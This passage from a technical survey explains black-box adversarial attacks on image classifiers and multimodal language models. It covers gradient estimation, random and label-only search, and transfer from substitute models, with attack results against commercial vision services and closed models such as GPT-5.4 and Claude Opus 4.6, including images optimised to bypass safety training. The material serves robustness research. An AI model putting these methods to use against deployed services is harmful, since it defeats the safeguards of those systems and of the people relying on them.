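Used directly, this formula is very noisy. Most of F(x + σu) is just F(x), which carries no information about the slope, and dividing by a small σ magnifies it. Since −u is as likely as u, the attacker can query both and subtract. With m pairs the estimate is

ĝ = (1/2σm) · Σ [ F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ) ] uᵢ,

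and F(x) cancels. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, an earlier version of the paper, showed that this is finite differences again, with random directions in place of single colour values. Each bracket divided by 2σ approximates the slope uᵢ · ∇F, so ĝ is roughly the average of (uᵢ · ∇F)uᵢ. Over many random directions, that average equals the gradient.

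Over a few directions it can be far off. If F is linear near x and the picture has d values, the expected squared error is

E‖ĝ − ∇F‖₂² = ((d + 1)/m) · ‖∇F‖₂².

For Inception v3 and 50 pairs, the error in the estimated gradient is about 73 times as long as the true gradient. The cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients is about √(m/d), or 0.014, where m is the number of pairs and d is the number of input dimensions. A perfect estimate would have a cosine of 1.

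Two queries give one slope whether the direction is random or a single colour value. Random directions still save queries because an l∞ budget limits the change to each value separately, so the attacker gains most by moving every value a little. For the linear score with weights of equal size, m pairs of queries on single values give the attacker the right sign for m values, and moving those achieves a fraction m/d of the largest possible shift. After m pairs in random directions, the attacker has a weak hint about every value. Moving them all by ε, following the signs of ĝ, achieves about 0.8·√(m/d) of the largest shift.

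With 5,775 pairs, the fractions are about 2% and 12%. For weights of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, these fractions give shifts of 1.8 and 9.8. In the earlier example, a score of 5 meant a confidence above 99%, so only the larger shift would change the prediction. In practice, the attacker takes a PGD step after each small batch of pairs. As long as the gradient changes slowly, the errors of successive batches partly cancel.

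Attacks on real networks can succeed even with poor gradient estimates. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) used the correct gradient sign for a randomly chosen 20% of the input values and a random sign for the rest. A single fast gradient sign step at ε = 0.05 still made the classifier mislabel more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images.

### Query counts on ImageNet

In the 2018 paper, the median attack that saw every class probability took 11,550 queries, or 5,775 pairs. Each photograph had a randomly chosen target class. ZOO's formula needs about 46 times as many queries for one full gradient. The 2018 paper gives a price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries for one commercial image service after a free allowance. At that price, without the allowance, the median attack would have cost about $28 and the single full gradient about $1,290.

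The 2017 version reports a mean of 24,780 queries for the same kind of test, so some pictures took far more than the median. On CIFAR-10, the mean was 4,910. Making a perturbation survive rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction took an average of 3.78 million queries over ten pictures, even with the perturbation limit doubled to 0.1.

In the partial-information setting, the API reports scores for only the top few classes, so an attacker who wants a photograph of skiers classified as "dog" gets no score for "dog". Ilyas and colleagues therefore started from a photograph of a dog. Their algorithm moves this image towards the skier photograph by projecting it onto the smallest l∞ box around the skier photograph that keeps "dog" on the returned list. It then uses NES to raise the score for "dog" within that box, which allows a smaller box in the next round. The algorithm repeats these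 steps, and the attack succeeds when the box has shrunk to ε and "dog" is the top class.

In the hardest case, where the API returns only one class and its probability, the median attack took about four times as many queries as with full scores. Many attacks on APIs that return only a label, covered in the next section, use the same starting trick.

### The Google Cloud Vision demonstration

Ilyas and colleagues then ran the partial-information attack on Google Cloud Vision. The service published no list of its labels, and its confidence scores were not probabilities. The original photograph received labels such as "skiing". The attack altered it within an l∞ budget of 0.1. The altered photograph still looked like skiers, but its top labels were "dog" at 91% and "dog like mammal" at 87%. The list still included "snow", "winter" and "ice", which correctly described the scene.

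This showed that a targeted attack could work against a commercial service whose model the attackers had never seen. The demonstration used only one photograph, so it gives no success rate, and its perturbation budget was more than three times the usual 8/255. The paper doesn't give the number of queries. *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017), a short account by the authors' research group, LabSix, offered both pictures for download so that anyone could try them on Google's demonstration page.

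Juuti, Atli and Asokan (2019), in *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient*, found that the altered picture no longer fooled the service in March 2019. They attacked the service again and reported success after about 500 queries on average, "instead of ≈20,000 as in previous works". At the prices of the time, this reduced the cost from about $26 to about $0.60.

Juuti's group used the same skier photograph and the same ε of 0.1 as the earlier attack, with a similar target, "Canidae" (the dog family) instead of "dog". Google had retrained the model in between, and Juuti and colleagues thought it was becoming more robust, which would make their result more impressive. But the figure of 20,000 is their own estimate, based on about 170 gradient estimates in the earlier attack.

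The two attacks also relied on different information. Juuti's group took their gradients from a collection of public ImageNet models, which requires no queries, and used the API mainly to check whether the target label was still on the list. The fortyfold reduction in queries therefore comes from having similar models, and is weak evidence of how much an attacker can learn from scores alone. A laboratory comparison on 100 photographs supports this. With one class and its score visible and a limit of 1,000 queries, the best version of the group's attack fooled Inception v3 on 75% of the photographs, with a median of 14 queries. The NES attack fooled it on none of them within that limit, but on 88% when allowed 100,000 queries.

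### Saving queries with what is known about gradients

Even without a second model, an attacker can guess a good deal about the gradient in advance. *Prior Convictions* explains why an attacker needs such knowledge to use far fewer queries than NES. When the number of queries is small compared with d, the NES estimate is nearly the same as the least-squares estimate, which is the shortest vector that agrees with all the measured slopes. If the gradient could be anything, least squares is the best possible method in a precise statistical sense.

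The gradients at successive steps of an attack are similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the last estimate is a good first guess at the next. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradient values, so an attacker can treat a square tile of pixels as one unknown, which divides the number of unknowns by the number of pixels in a tile. The paper builds both facts into an algorithm from bandit optimisation, the study of repeated choices where one sees only the outcome of the option chosen. The algorithm carries its guess from step to step and uses its queries to correct it.

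The table gives its results for untargeted l∞ attacks on Inception v3, with at most 10,000 queries per picture.

| Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries, own successes | Mean queries, pictures NES solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandit, earlier steps only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandit, earlier steps and tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

In the middle row, using earlier steps halved the failures but slightly raised the mean number of queries. That mean covers only successful attacks, so a method that solves more of the hard pictures can look slower. On the pictures that NES had also solved, the same method needed about 30% fewer queries than NES.

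*AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) shrinks the search space. In the standard theory, the error of gradient descent with estimated gradients falls as √(d/T) after T steps, where d is the number of dimensions searched, so the number of steps needed grows in proportion to d. AutoZOOM therefore searches over a short vector δ′, which a decoder D expands into a full-size perturbation, giving the modified input x + D(δ′). The decoder can be a plain image resizer, as in ZOO, or a neural network trained to reconstruct natural images from compressed versions.

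AutoZOOM also replaces ZOO's single colour values with random directions. For a random unit vector v, its estimate is

b · ( f(x + βv) − f(x) ) / β · v,

averaged over q directions. Setting b = d gives the right gradient on average for small β, but Tu's error bound then contains a term d/q, the same growth with dimension as in NES. A smaller b makes the estimate systematically too short and removes most of the random error. Since the optimiser can adjust its step length anyway, this is a good exchange. AutoZOOM uses one direction per estimate until it first succeeds, then several to make the perturbation smaller.

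AutoZOOM reduced the mean number of queries by at least 93% compared with ZOO on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The learned decoder did better than the resizer, though the resizer alone saved many queries. However, a smaller search space may contain no successful perturbation. In Chen's experiment, ZOO could not change the bagel's label when it searched over 32 by 32 pixels, and reached "grand piano" only by enlarging the search space in stages.

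### Random search

An attacker can also try changes without estimating the gradient and keep those that move the scores toward a wrong answer. SimBA, by Guo and colleagues, picks a random direction from a fixed set of perpendicular directions and adds or subtracts a step along it. Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, changes square blocks of the image and is now the black-box part of AutoAttack, a standard robustness test.

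Square Attack tracks the margin between the score of the right class and that of its nearest rival. In each round it chooses a square at a random position, moves the pixels inside it to the edge of the budget, either +ε or −ε from the original for each colour, and queries the model with the changed picture. If the margin has fallen, it keeps the change. Otherwise it goes back to the previous picture. The search stops when the margin becomes negative, which means the model has misclassified the picture. The squares start large and shrink as the search goes on.

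The linear argument helps explain why Square Attack works. The most damaging l∞ perturbation of a linear score puts every value at the edge of its range, and Square Attack tries only such values. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes, so their effects usually add up when a whole square is moved in one direction. Large squares allow quick progress early on, but later they would overwrite many earlier improvements, so smaller squares then have a better chance of lowering the margin.

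Each proposed square takes one query to test, while a symmetric finite-difference estimate of a slope takes two, and the tested image is already a candidate adversarial example. The attacker learns little from a rejected square except that it didn't help. But the attack only has to compare two margins, so it depends less than finite differences do on tiny changes in the scores, which an API could hide by rounding.

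### Query counts in 2026

*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) compares these two random searches with a new attack called RIBA. For each picture, RIBA trains a small network to predict how well a perturbation will work, measured by the same gap between log confidences that ZOO used. It also adjusts a probability distribution from which it draws the next perturbation. It repeatedly updates both the network and the distribution using all the stored answers, so old queries remain useful. RIBA needs much more computation per query, which runs on the attacker's own machine.

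The main test was an untargeted attack at ε = 8/255 on a ResNet-18 with about 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. It used all 9,498 test images that the model classified correctly, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 99.81% | 233 | 116 |
| Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |

Estimating a single gradient with ZOO's formula would take 6,144 queries on images of this size. All three attacks usually finished with less than 2% of that number. RIBA's lead over Square Attack is probably somewhat inflated, because Krone and colleagues tuned RIBA on this model but ran the other attacks with the recommended settings.

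These counts are not comparable to the 11,550 queries from 2018, which were for targeted attacks on larger images with 1,000 classes. Untargeted attacks on Inception v3 allow a fairer comparison. With a limit of 10,000 queries, NES failed on 22.2% of images in 2018 and the full bandit method on 4.6%. In the 2026 tests, at ε = 0.05, SimBA failed on 15.2% and Square Attack on 0.4%. The test images differ, so small gaps mean little, but the fall from 22.2% to 0.4% is too large for that difference to explain. Most of that progress came before RIBA. Against ViT-B/16, an image model that uses the transformer design common in language models, RIBA lowered the median query count by a further 22.5%, though its mean on ImageNet did not quite match the best.

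All of these models had ordinary training. Query counts are harder to interpret for a model trained against attacks, because many pictures may have no adversarial example within the perturbation budget. The mean query count over successful attacks leaves those pictures out, so it may look low even when the model resists most attempts. A better measure is how close the black-box success rate comes to that of a strong white-box attack. Krone and colleagues report that RIBA matched white-box attacks on an adversarially trained model. If that holds more widely, such a model's protection comes from its training, and keeping its parameters secret adds little as long as the API returns scores.

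## Attacks that use only the returned label

An attacker who has two images with different labels knows that the decision boundary runs somewhere between them, even though a single label doesn't show how far an image is from the boundary. Suppose a photograph labelled "panda" and another labelled "gibbon" are 60 units apart in l2 distance. The attacker queries an equal blend of the two, checks the label, and keeps the half of the line on which the label changes. Each repetition halves the interval, so ten queries locate the crossing point to within 60/2¹⁰, or about 0.06 units.

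A straight line from the original photograph to a random image of another class usually crosses the decision boundary far from the original. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured a median l2 distance of 54 to this crossing point on ResNet-50, more than four times the 12.2 that a budget of 8/255 allows. Label-only attacks therefore spend most of their queries looking for a closer point on the boundary.

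### Walking along the boundary

Boundary Attack, by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), uses a random walk to find a mislabelled image close to the original. It starts from an image that the model already mislabels. In each round, it tries a small random step to the side, followed by a short step towards the original, and keeps the result if the label is still wrong. The method assumes almost nothing about the shape of the model's decision boundary, but it is slow because a random step barely moves the image in a useful direction.

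Brunner (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Image Classifiers With Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, made the walk less random by favouring smooth perturbations and regions where the two images differ, and by using gradients from other models. The resulting attack succeeded against popular cloud services. No classifier Brunner tested was completely robust, although a few defences helped.

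HopSkipJump, by Jianbo Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), estimates which way the boundary faces. Let φ(x) be +1 if the model gives x a label that the attacker wants and −1 otherwise. At a boundary point x, the attacker draws B random directions u₁, …, u_B of length 1 and computes

ĝ = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b,

where δ is a small step. Directions that lead to the wanted side count positively and the others negatively. The parts parallel to the boundary tend to cancel, which leaves an estimate of the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. In round t, the attacker moves along ĝ by the current distance to the original divided by √t, then uses binary search to return to the boundary along the line to the original.

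A picture with only two colour values, a and b, shows why this works. The original picture is (0, 0), and the model answers "panda" whenever 3a + 4b is below 20. The attacker starts from (0, 5), a boundary point at a distance of 5 from the original, but the nearest boundary point is (2.4, 3.2), at a distance of 4.

1. The attacker tests one small step in each of four directions. Right and up give a wrong label, while left and down give "panda".
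2. The estimator gives ĝ = ¼[(1, 0) + (0, 1) − (−1, 0) − (0, −1)] = (0.5, 0.5), about 8 degrees from the true normal.
3. A step of length 5 along ĝ leads to (3.54, 8.54), which is farther from the original but well inside the wrong region.
4. Binary search towards the original stops at (1.58, 3.81), at a distance of 4.13.

A second round with the same four directions reduces the distance to 4.02.

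### What the estimate needs

Real images have too many dimensions for four labels to be enough. Li, Xu and colleagues proved in *QEBA* that, for very small δ and perpendicular sample directions, the expected cosine between the estimated and true normals is c·√(B/n), where B is the number of labels, n is the number of dimensions, and c is about 0.8 when n is large. With 100 labels and 150,528 dimensions, the cosine is about 0.02. The score-based estimates in the previous section reach about 0.026 with 100 pairs of queries, so a label at the boundary is nearly as informative as a measured slope. Label-only attacks need more queries mainly because they must find the boundary, return to it after every step, and start far from the original.

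The proof assumes that the normal changes slowly near x. Li and colleagues' lower bound on the cosine contains the factor

2(1 − a²)^((n−1)/2) − 1, with a = Lδ/(2‖∇S‖),

where S is the wanted class's lead over its nearest rival and L limits how fast the gradient of S can change. For n = 150,528, the factor is positive only if a is below about 0.003. A strongly curved boundary therefore requires a very small δ, but rounding to 8-bit colours can erase very small steps. If the binary search stops too far from the boundary, all the test points get the same label and ĝ is just an average of random directions. Curvature can also leave the attacker at a point that is closer than its neighbours while a nearer part of the boundary lies elsewhere.

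Randomly flipped labels harm the binary search more than the estimator. If a service flips each label with probability p, the average estimate shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2p, and the attacker needs about 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many labels to match the original accuracy, or about six times as many at p = 0.3. In a binary search, one wrong label makes the search discard the half that contains the crossing, and at p = 0.1, ten labels in a row are all correct only 35% of the time. Repeating each query and taking the majority label helps but requires more queries.

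### Directions and circles

RayS, by Jinghui Chen and Gu (2020), estimates no normal. It considers only directions d in which every value moves by the same amount, up or down, and looks for the direction with the smallest

g(d) = min { r > 0 : the model mislabels x + rd }.

RayS starts with every sign positive. It flips the signs in one half of the image, then the other half, then each quarter, each eighth and so on, and keeps a flip only if g falls. In the two-value example, the first direction (1, 1) reaches the boundary at r = 20/7, or about 2.86, which is already the smallest possible l∞ distance. Flipping the first sign gives r = 20, so RayS rejects that flip.

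Like Square Attack, RayS assumes that good l∞ perturbations sit at the corners of the permitted box and that neighbouring pixels often need the same sign. It measures the distance to the decision boundary directly, so the boundary's curvature matters less than it does for HopSkipJump. However, a direction may cross the boundary several times, and binary search may miss the nearest crossing. A false answer from the API can do lasting harm to the search by making a bad direction look like the best so far.

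SurFree, by Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2021), searches along a circle whose diameter runs from the original to the current boundary point. If the boundary is a straight line in the plane of the circle, its nearest point to the original lies on the circle. In the example, the circle with a diameter from (0, 0) to (0, 5) passes through the nearest boundary point, (2.4, 3.2), and a binary search along the arc finds it. With real images, SurFree picks a random plane, searches the arc, and repeats with another plane. If the boundary is curved, the nearest point no longer lies exactly on the circle, so each search makes less progress. SurFree still checks the label of every point it accepts, so a poor guess wastes queries but doesn't produce a false success unless the returned labels are random.

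### QEBA: fewer dimensions

Li and colleagues kept HopSkipJump's three steps but drew the random directions from a smaller space of n dimensions. If ρ is the share of the gradient's length that lies in this space, the expected cosine becomes c·ρ·√(B/n). The smaller space helps only if it contains more of the gradient than a randomly chosen space of the same size would, because in a random space ρ shrinks as fast as √(B/n) grows.

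Li and colleagues tried drawing noise from three smaller spaces, each with 9,408 dimensions, a sixteenth of the original number. The first consists of small noise images enlarged to full size, and the second uses only low frequencies, which are patterns that change slowly across the picture. The third uses the main components of gradients that five public models produce on 280,000 ImageNet images. They report that such a space can hold ρ = 0.5 of the gradient and raise the cosine between the estimated and true gradients from 0.02 to about 0.06. Their formula gives only about 0.04, but even that doubling would otherwise take four times as many queries.

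The main test was a targeted attack on ResNet-18 with 50 pairs of ImageNet photographs. An attack succeeded if the mean squared error was at most 0.001. This corresponds to an l2 length of 12.3, almost the same as changing every value by 8/255.

| Queries | HopSkipJump | QEBA, enlarged noise | QEBA, low frequencies | QEBA, gradient components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
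| 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| 20,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |

With 50 pairs, the differences between the three versions are too small to matter. The gradient components took far more preparation and did no better than plain resizing, perhaps because 280,000 images are too few to find the right components in so many dimensions.

On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the model distinguished between 100 people and was much easier to fool. At a tenth of the permitted error and 5,000 queries, the QEBA versions succeeded on 90% to 96% of the pairs and HopSkipJump on 76%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference from ImageNet to the smaller number of classes.

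Li and colleagues also attacked two commercial face services, using only the yes-or-no decision. They aimed to make Face++ classify photographs of a man and a woman as the same person, and to make Microsoft Azure detect no face in a photograph of a woman. Both services received 8-bit images, so the researchers rounded each test image themselves and used the change that remained after rounding in the estimator.

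After about 6,100 queries to Face++, HopSkipJump's image had a mean squared error of 0.0144 and showed two pairs of eyes, while the low-frequency version of QEBA reached an error of 0.0026. After about 6,400 queries to Azure, HopSkipJump's error was 0.0148 and its image still showed the outline of a cat's ears from the starting image. The best QEBA version again reached 0.0026. That error corresponds to an l2 length of about 20, well above the usual budget of 12.2. Each case study used one pair of images, so neither measures a success rate, but they show that QEBA's advantage over HopSkipJump carried over to services whose models the attackers had never seen.

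### A better first direction

Liu and colleagues improve on RayS by choosing a better first direction. They divide the photograph into small blocks, measure how strongly each frequency varies between blocks, and draw noise with the same variation. The signs of this noise form the first direction, without using any queries. On ResNet-50, the median l∞ distance to the boundary was 0.069 in this direction and 0.533 in RayS's all-positive direction. The search then flips whole runs of neighbouring values that share a sign. With 8-by-8 blocks, this leaves about 11,000 runs to search instead of roughly 150,000 values.

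The table gives success rates for untargeted attacks on 200 ImageNet photographs, with an l∞ budget of 0.05. ADBA is a variant of RayS that compares directions in pairs.

| Attack | 50 queries | 200 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 17.5% | 20.5% | 21.0% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 51.0% | 89.5% | 100% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 71.0% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Liu and colleagues | 55.0% | 75.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

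A success rate of at least 50% means that an attack's median perturbation is at most 0.05. The new attack reaches this level within 50 queries, and RayS and ADBA reach it within 200. HopSkipJump's median is still above 0.05 after 5,000 queries. However, the l∞ norm favours attacks that change every value by the same amount. Measured by squared error, HopSkipJump's median in Li's harder targeted test was about 0.001 after 10,000 queries.

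Liu's group also tested four commercial labelling services at the same budget. The version of their attack that picks the block size for each image succeeded on 100% of images at Imagga and Google, 90% at Baidu and 75% at Tencent, with about 20 queries on average. ADBA's success rates ranged from 33% to 83%. On services with thousands of overlapping labels, some of the label changes counted as successes may be trivial. Against an ImageNet model trained to resist attacks, the better version had only a small advantage over RayS, succeeding on 50.5% of images within 1,000 queries compared with 44.5%.

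The theory is weaker than these results. One theorem states that, with enough random sign directions, at least one will probably agree with the gradient to any chosen degree. Reaching a cosine of 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image takes about 1.5 × 10¹³ directions, even with the most favourable constant. A second theorem shows that RayS approaches the gradient's signs if the gradient is bounded and the errors in choosing blocks stay small, which an attacker who sees only labels can't check.

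The theorem about the first direction assumes that a Gaussian stand-in for the gradient shares the image's frequency pattern and matches the true gradient closely enough. The supporting measurements are mixed. On ResNet-50, the correlation between frequency variation and the model's sensitivity was above 0.9 in the two colour channels but only 0.03 in brightness, the channel to which the models were most sensitive. The results on query savings also assume that the gradient's signs form coherent blocks and that the first direction already agrees slightly with them. None of these theorems guarantees an adversarial example within a given budget.

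### Why targeted attacks cost more

An untargeted attack can use whichever part of the boundary is nearest. In the panda example from the section on noise, the untargeted attack found an error about eight times closer than the targeted attack did. Labels are also less useful in a targeted attack, because the attacker learns only whether the input has reached the target class, whichever other class the model returns.

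In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how hard it is to find a first direction that leads from an ImageNet photograph to a randomly chosen target class. They built each direction from the signs of the difference between the photograph and another image. 10.1% of directions reached the target class when the other image belonged to that class, and 0.5% did when it belonged to a different class. Ordinary RayS, which does not use another image, found no successful direction on ImageNet within 10,000 queries.

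GuidedRay starts from an image of the target class. It makes varied copies by adding noise, rotating, cropping or changing colours, turns each copy into a sign direction, and tests each direction with one query. Once a query returns the target label, GuidedRay switches to RayS. Varied copies matter because similar directions tend to fail together. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, at least one direction succeeded in 73% of trials with 200 similar directions and in 98% with 200 varied ones. Yuan and colleagues support the method with experiments but offer no formal guarantee.

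With 5,000 queries and one target image, GuidedRay's targeted attack succeeded on 40.2% of ImageNet photographs at a perturbation budget of 0.2, compared with 35.5% for HopSkipJump and none for RayS. Its untargeted attack succeeded on 93.9% at a budget of only 0.03, almost the same as RayS at 93.4%. With 30 target images instead of one, the targeted attack passed 50% within 1,000 queries and reached 77.4% by 5,000. On a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist attacks, GuidedRay succeeded only 5.7% of the time, compared with 81.0% on an ordinary model.

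### A guarantee with a strong premise

In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) present an attack that they claim provably succeeds. They query the hidden model on 300 images and train a small substitute model on its labels. They then run a white-box attack on the substitute and send the resulting image to the hidden model. If the attack fails, they add the failed image and its label to the training set, shrink the search region around that image, and start another round.

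The proof rests on the substitute's smoothness. Let γ be the most that its scores can change per unit of l∞ distance, and let ε′ be a lower bound on half its lead for the right label on every training image. Two images closer than ε′/γ must then get the same label from the substitute. With an initial search radius r and a shrinking factor t below 1, successive images are that close after about

ln(rγ/ε′) / ln(1/t)

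rounds. If the substitute mislabels the newest image, it must also mislabel the previous one. But it learned that image's label from the hidden model, so the hidden model must have been wrong as well.

The argument assumes bounded gradients, a substitute that fits every training label with the required lead, and a successful attack on the substitute in every round. The last assumption matters most. If the hidden model is robust throughout the search region, every label it returns there is correct, and attacks on the substitute must eventually fail. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee an adversarial example for an arbitrary model.

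The number of rounds may also be too large to be practical. The experiments used r = 0.125, t = 0.99 and a limit of 500 queries, of which the first 300 went into the training set. The bound is within the remaining 200 queries only if γ/ε′ is below about 60, but the paper gives no value for γ or ε′.

With about 500 queries per image on ResNet-50, the method's mean l∞ perturbation over 100 ImageNet photographs was 0.153, compared with 0.180 for GeoDA, another geometric label-only attack, and 0.361 for HopSkipJump. These means can't be compared with the medians above, because a few difficult photographs can raise a mean. The mean of 0.153 is also larger than the search radius of 0.125 for which Chistyakova and Pautov state their guarantee, so at least some of the successful attacks fall outside the guarantee.

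## Attacks built on a substitute model

The attacks in the last two sections query the hidden model, often hundreds or thousands of times, to learn how it responds. An attacker can avoid most of these queries by working on a substitute model with known parameters. The attacker uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to find an image that fools the substitute, then sends that adversarial example to the hidden model. If the hidden model also gets it wrong, the example has transferred. The search doesn't query the hidden model, so it works the same whether the API returns scores, labels or free text.

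### How much agreement transfer needs

The two models don't have to be very alike. Let g be the gradient of the substitute's loss at an image, and h the gradient of the hidden model's loss. A fast gradient sign step on the substitute, δ = ε · sign(g), changes the hidden model's loss by about

ε · Σ hᵢ · sign(gᵢ).

If all entries of h have the same size, and g and h agree in sign for a share a of the input values, the change is 2a − 1 times the largest change the budget allows. Random signs give a = 0.5 and, on average, no change. In the linear example from the first section, the largest shift was about 47, so a substitute with the right sign for only 56% of the values shifts the score by about 5.6, which is enough to reverse a confident answer. The earlier experiment with partly random gradient signs gave a similar result in a real network.

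A targeted attack requires closer agreement between the substitute and the attacked model than an untargeted attack does, because two models may share many directions that lead away from "panda" without sharing the one that leads to "gibbon".

### From trained copies to ensembles

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained substitute models on the labels an API returned. They started with a small set of inputs, then used the substitute's gradients to choose new ones in directions where its output was changing fastest. The API's labels for these new inputs revealed errors in the substitute's decision boundary, and further training on them brought it closer to the hidden model's boundary. Adversarial examples made on such substitutes fooled classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google.

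An attacker can avoid the queries needed to train a substitute this way by using a public model instead. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) worked with existing ImageNet classifiers. Untargeted examples transferred readily between the classifiers, but targeted examples rarely produced the target label on a different one. Targeted transfer improved when the researchers optimised one perturbation against several substitutes at once, known as an ensemble. Some of these examples also misled Clarifai, a commercial labelling service whose model and training data the researchers did not know. An ensemble helps because an error that several different models share is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one of them.

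Choosing a good substitute is harder than these early results suggest. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao et al., 2022), a large study of major cloud platforms, found that no substitute architecture was consistently best and that simpler substitutes did not reliably help. An attacker therefore can't pick the right model in advance, which is another reason to combine several.

### Why models share errors

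Models trained on similar data learn similar fragile features, for the reasons given in the first section's predictive-features account. Models that read images and answer in text may also share parts, since many use a ready-made image encoder such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. An attacker can download CLIP and look for a perturbation that makes it encode a panda as something else. If the hidden model's encoder makes the same error, its language model receives an encoding of the wrong object.

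Companies rarely publish which encoder a commercial model uses, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect. Some of it comes from *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026), which describes an attack called FRA-Attack. ("MLLM" stands for multimodal large language model.) Letting a model reason at length before answering hardly changed the results. The attack succeeded on GPT-5.4 in 44.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 46.1% with it, and on Claude Opus 4.6 in 76.8% without it and 74.0% with it. This would be expected if the error arises before the reasoning begins.

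Other experiments seem to contradict the idea that image attacks transfer. In 2024, two research groups optimised images that made a vision-language model comply with harmful requests, but the images did not work on other vision-language models. Optimising against eight models at once did not help. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains the conflicting results by distinguishing changes to a model's input from changes to its internal representation of that input.

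The argument starts with a network f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ turns the input into a list of H numbers, the representation, and w holds the weights that turn this list into a score. A second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so both networks give the same score for every input, and any perturbation of the input changes both scores equally. But adding δ to the representation changes the first score by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ.

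If Q is a random rotation or reflection, these two changes are nearly unrelated. For the δ of a given l2 length that most harms the first network, the ratio of the harm to the second network to the harm to the first has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√H. With H = 4,096, the ratio is typically under 2% in magnitude, and δ is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

The proof assumes that the two networks compute the same function, so it doesn't explain why separately trained models would make the same errors. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks also differ by more than a rotation, so they trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. They looked for a single perturbation that would make 20 images of one class look like another chosen class. When they perturbed the images, the attack worked about as well on the other networks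 as on those it was made for, or slightly less well. When they perturbed an internal layer, the attack mostly failed to transfer, with partial exceptions at the first layer, where the networks may not yet have diverged much.

Attacks on internal representations transferred between language models derived from the same model. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama model on three datasets and saved 13 versions. The average cosine similarity between the representations of any two versions was above 0.9, and attacks often worked as well on a second version as on the first. The similarity between independently developed models was below 0.05, and attacks mostly failed to transfer. A company that builds its service by fine-tuning a public model may therefore be exposed to attacks that would not work on an independently trained model.

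Gupta and colleagues suggest that the image attacks failed to transfer because a picture acts on a vision-language model much like a change to the model's internal representation. An adapter translates the encoder's output into a form the language model can process, and each model's adapter does this differently. In their measurements, no two models had similar representations of the same image just after the adapter. The attacks did transfer when they optimised the perturbation at that point, using only the language model that follows.

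Other attacks that use images can still transfer between models. The failed attacks tried to make the language model ignore its safety training, which probably requires a precise signal in the adapter's output. Making a model describe a panda as a fire hydrant only requires the image encoder to produce something close to its usual encoding of a hydrant, which each model's own adapter then translates correctly. The perturbation also changes pixels, which all the models receive in the same form, so transfer is consistent with the proof. In recent tests on commercial models, such attacks often transferred.

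### Making a commercial model describe another picture

The strongest published results come from the IAU-FOA attack in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026). In each trial, the attack perturbs a source photograph x so that a model describes it as if it were an unrelated target photograph t. Its five substitute models are three versions of CLIP, the vision-language model InternVL3-1B, and DINOv2, the image model that did well on ImageNet-C.

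Let zₘ(x) be the list of numbers with which substitute m summarises a whole image. In outline, the attack minimises

Σₘ wₘ · [ 1 − cos( zₘ(x + δ), zₘ(t) ) + λ · Lₘ ], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The cosine is 1 when the two summaries point in the same direction. The weights wₘ change during the search, while λ is fixed. Lₘ compares local details that a single summary would lose.

To compute Lₘ, the attack divides the parts of each picture into ten clusters of similar content and matches the clusters of one picture with those of the other. If Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between cluster i of the altered picture and cluster j of the target, and Pᵢⱼ is the share of the matching assigned to that pair, then

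Lₘ = Σ Pᵢⱼ (1 − Sᵢⱼ).

This is an optimal transport problem, which asks for the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. The standard version requires every cluster to be matched in full. If the source image shows a panda among bamboo leaves and the target shows a hydrant on a street, the leaves would have to match something in the street scene, perhaps a patch of grass that one encoder happens to represent similarly. IAU-FOA relaxes this requirement for clusters without a good counterpart, so that accidental resemblances have less influence on the perturbation. It also optimises over copies of the image with different brightness and colour balance.

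Jia and colleagues removed each component in turn and attacked six commercial models with 100 pairs of photographs. The full attack succeeded 85.5% of the time. Without the brightness and colour changes, the rate fell to 67.5%, and without the local comparison, to 69.2%. Using standard optimal transport instead lowered the rate by only 4.3 points. Much of the attack's strength seems to come from perturbations that still work when the colours shift, a fairly simple property that different encoders might well share.

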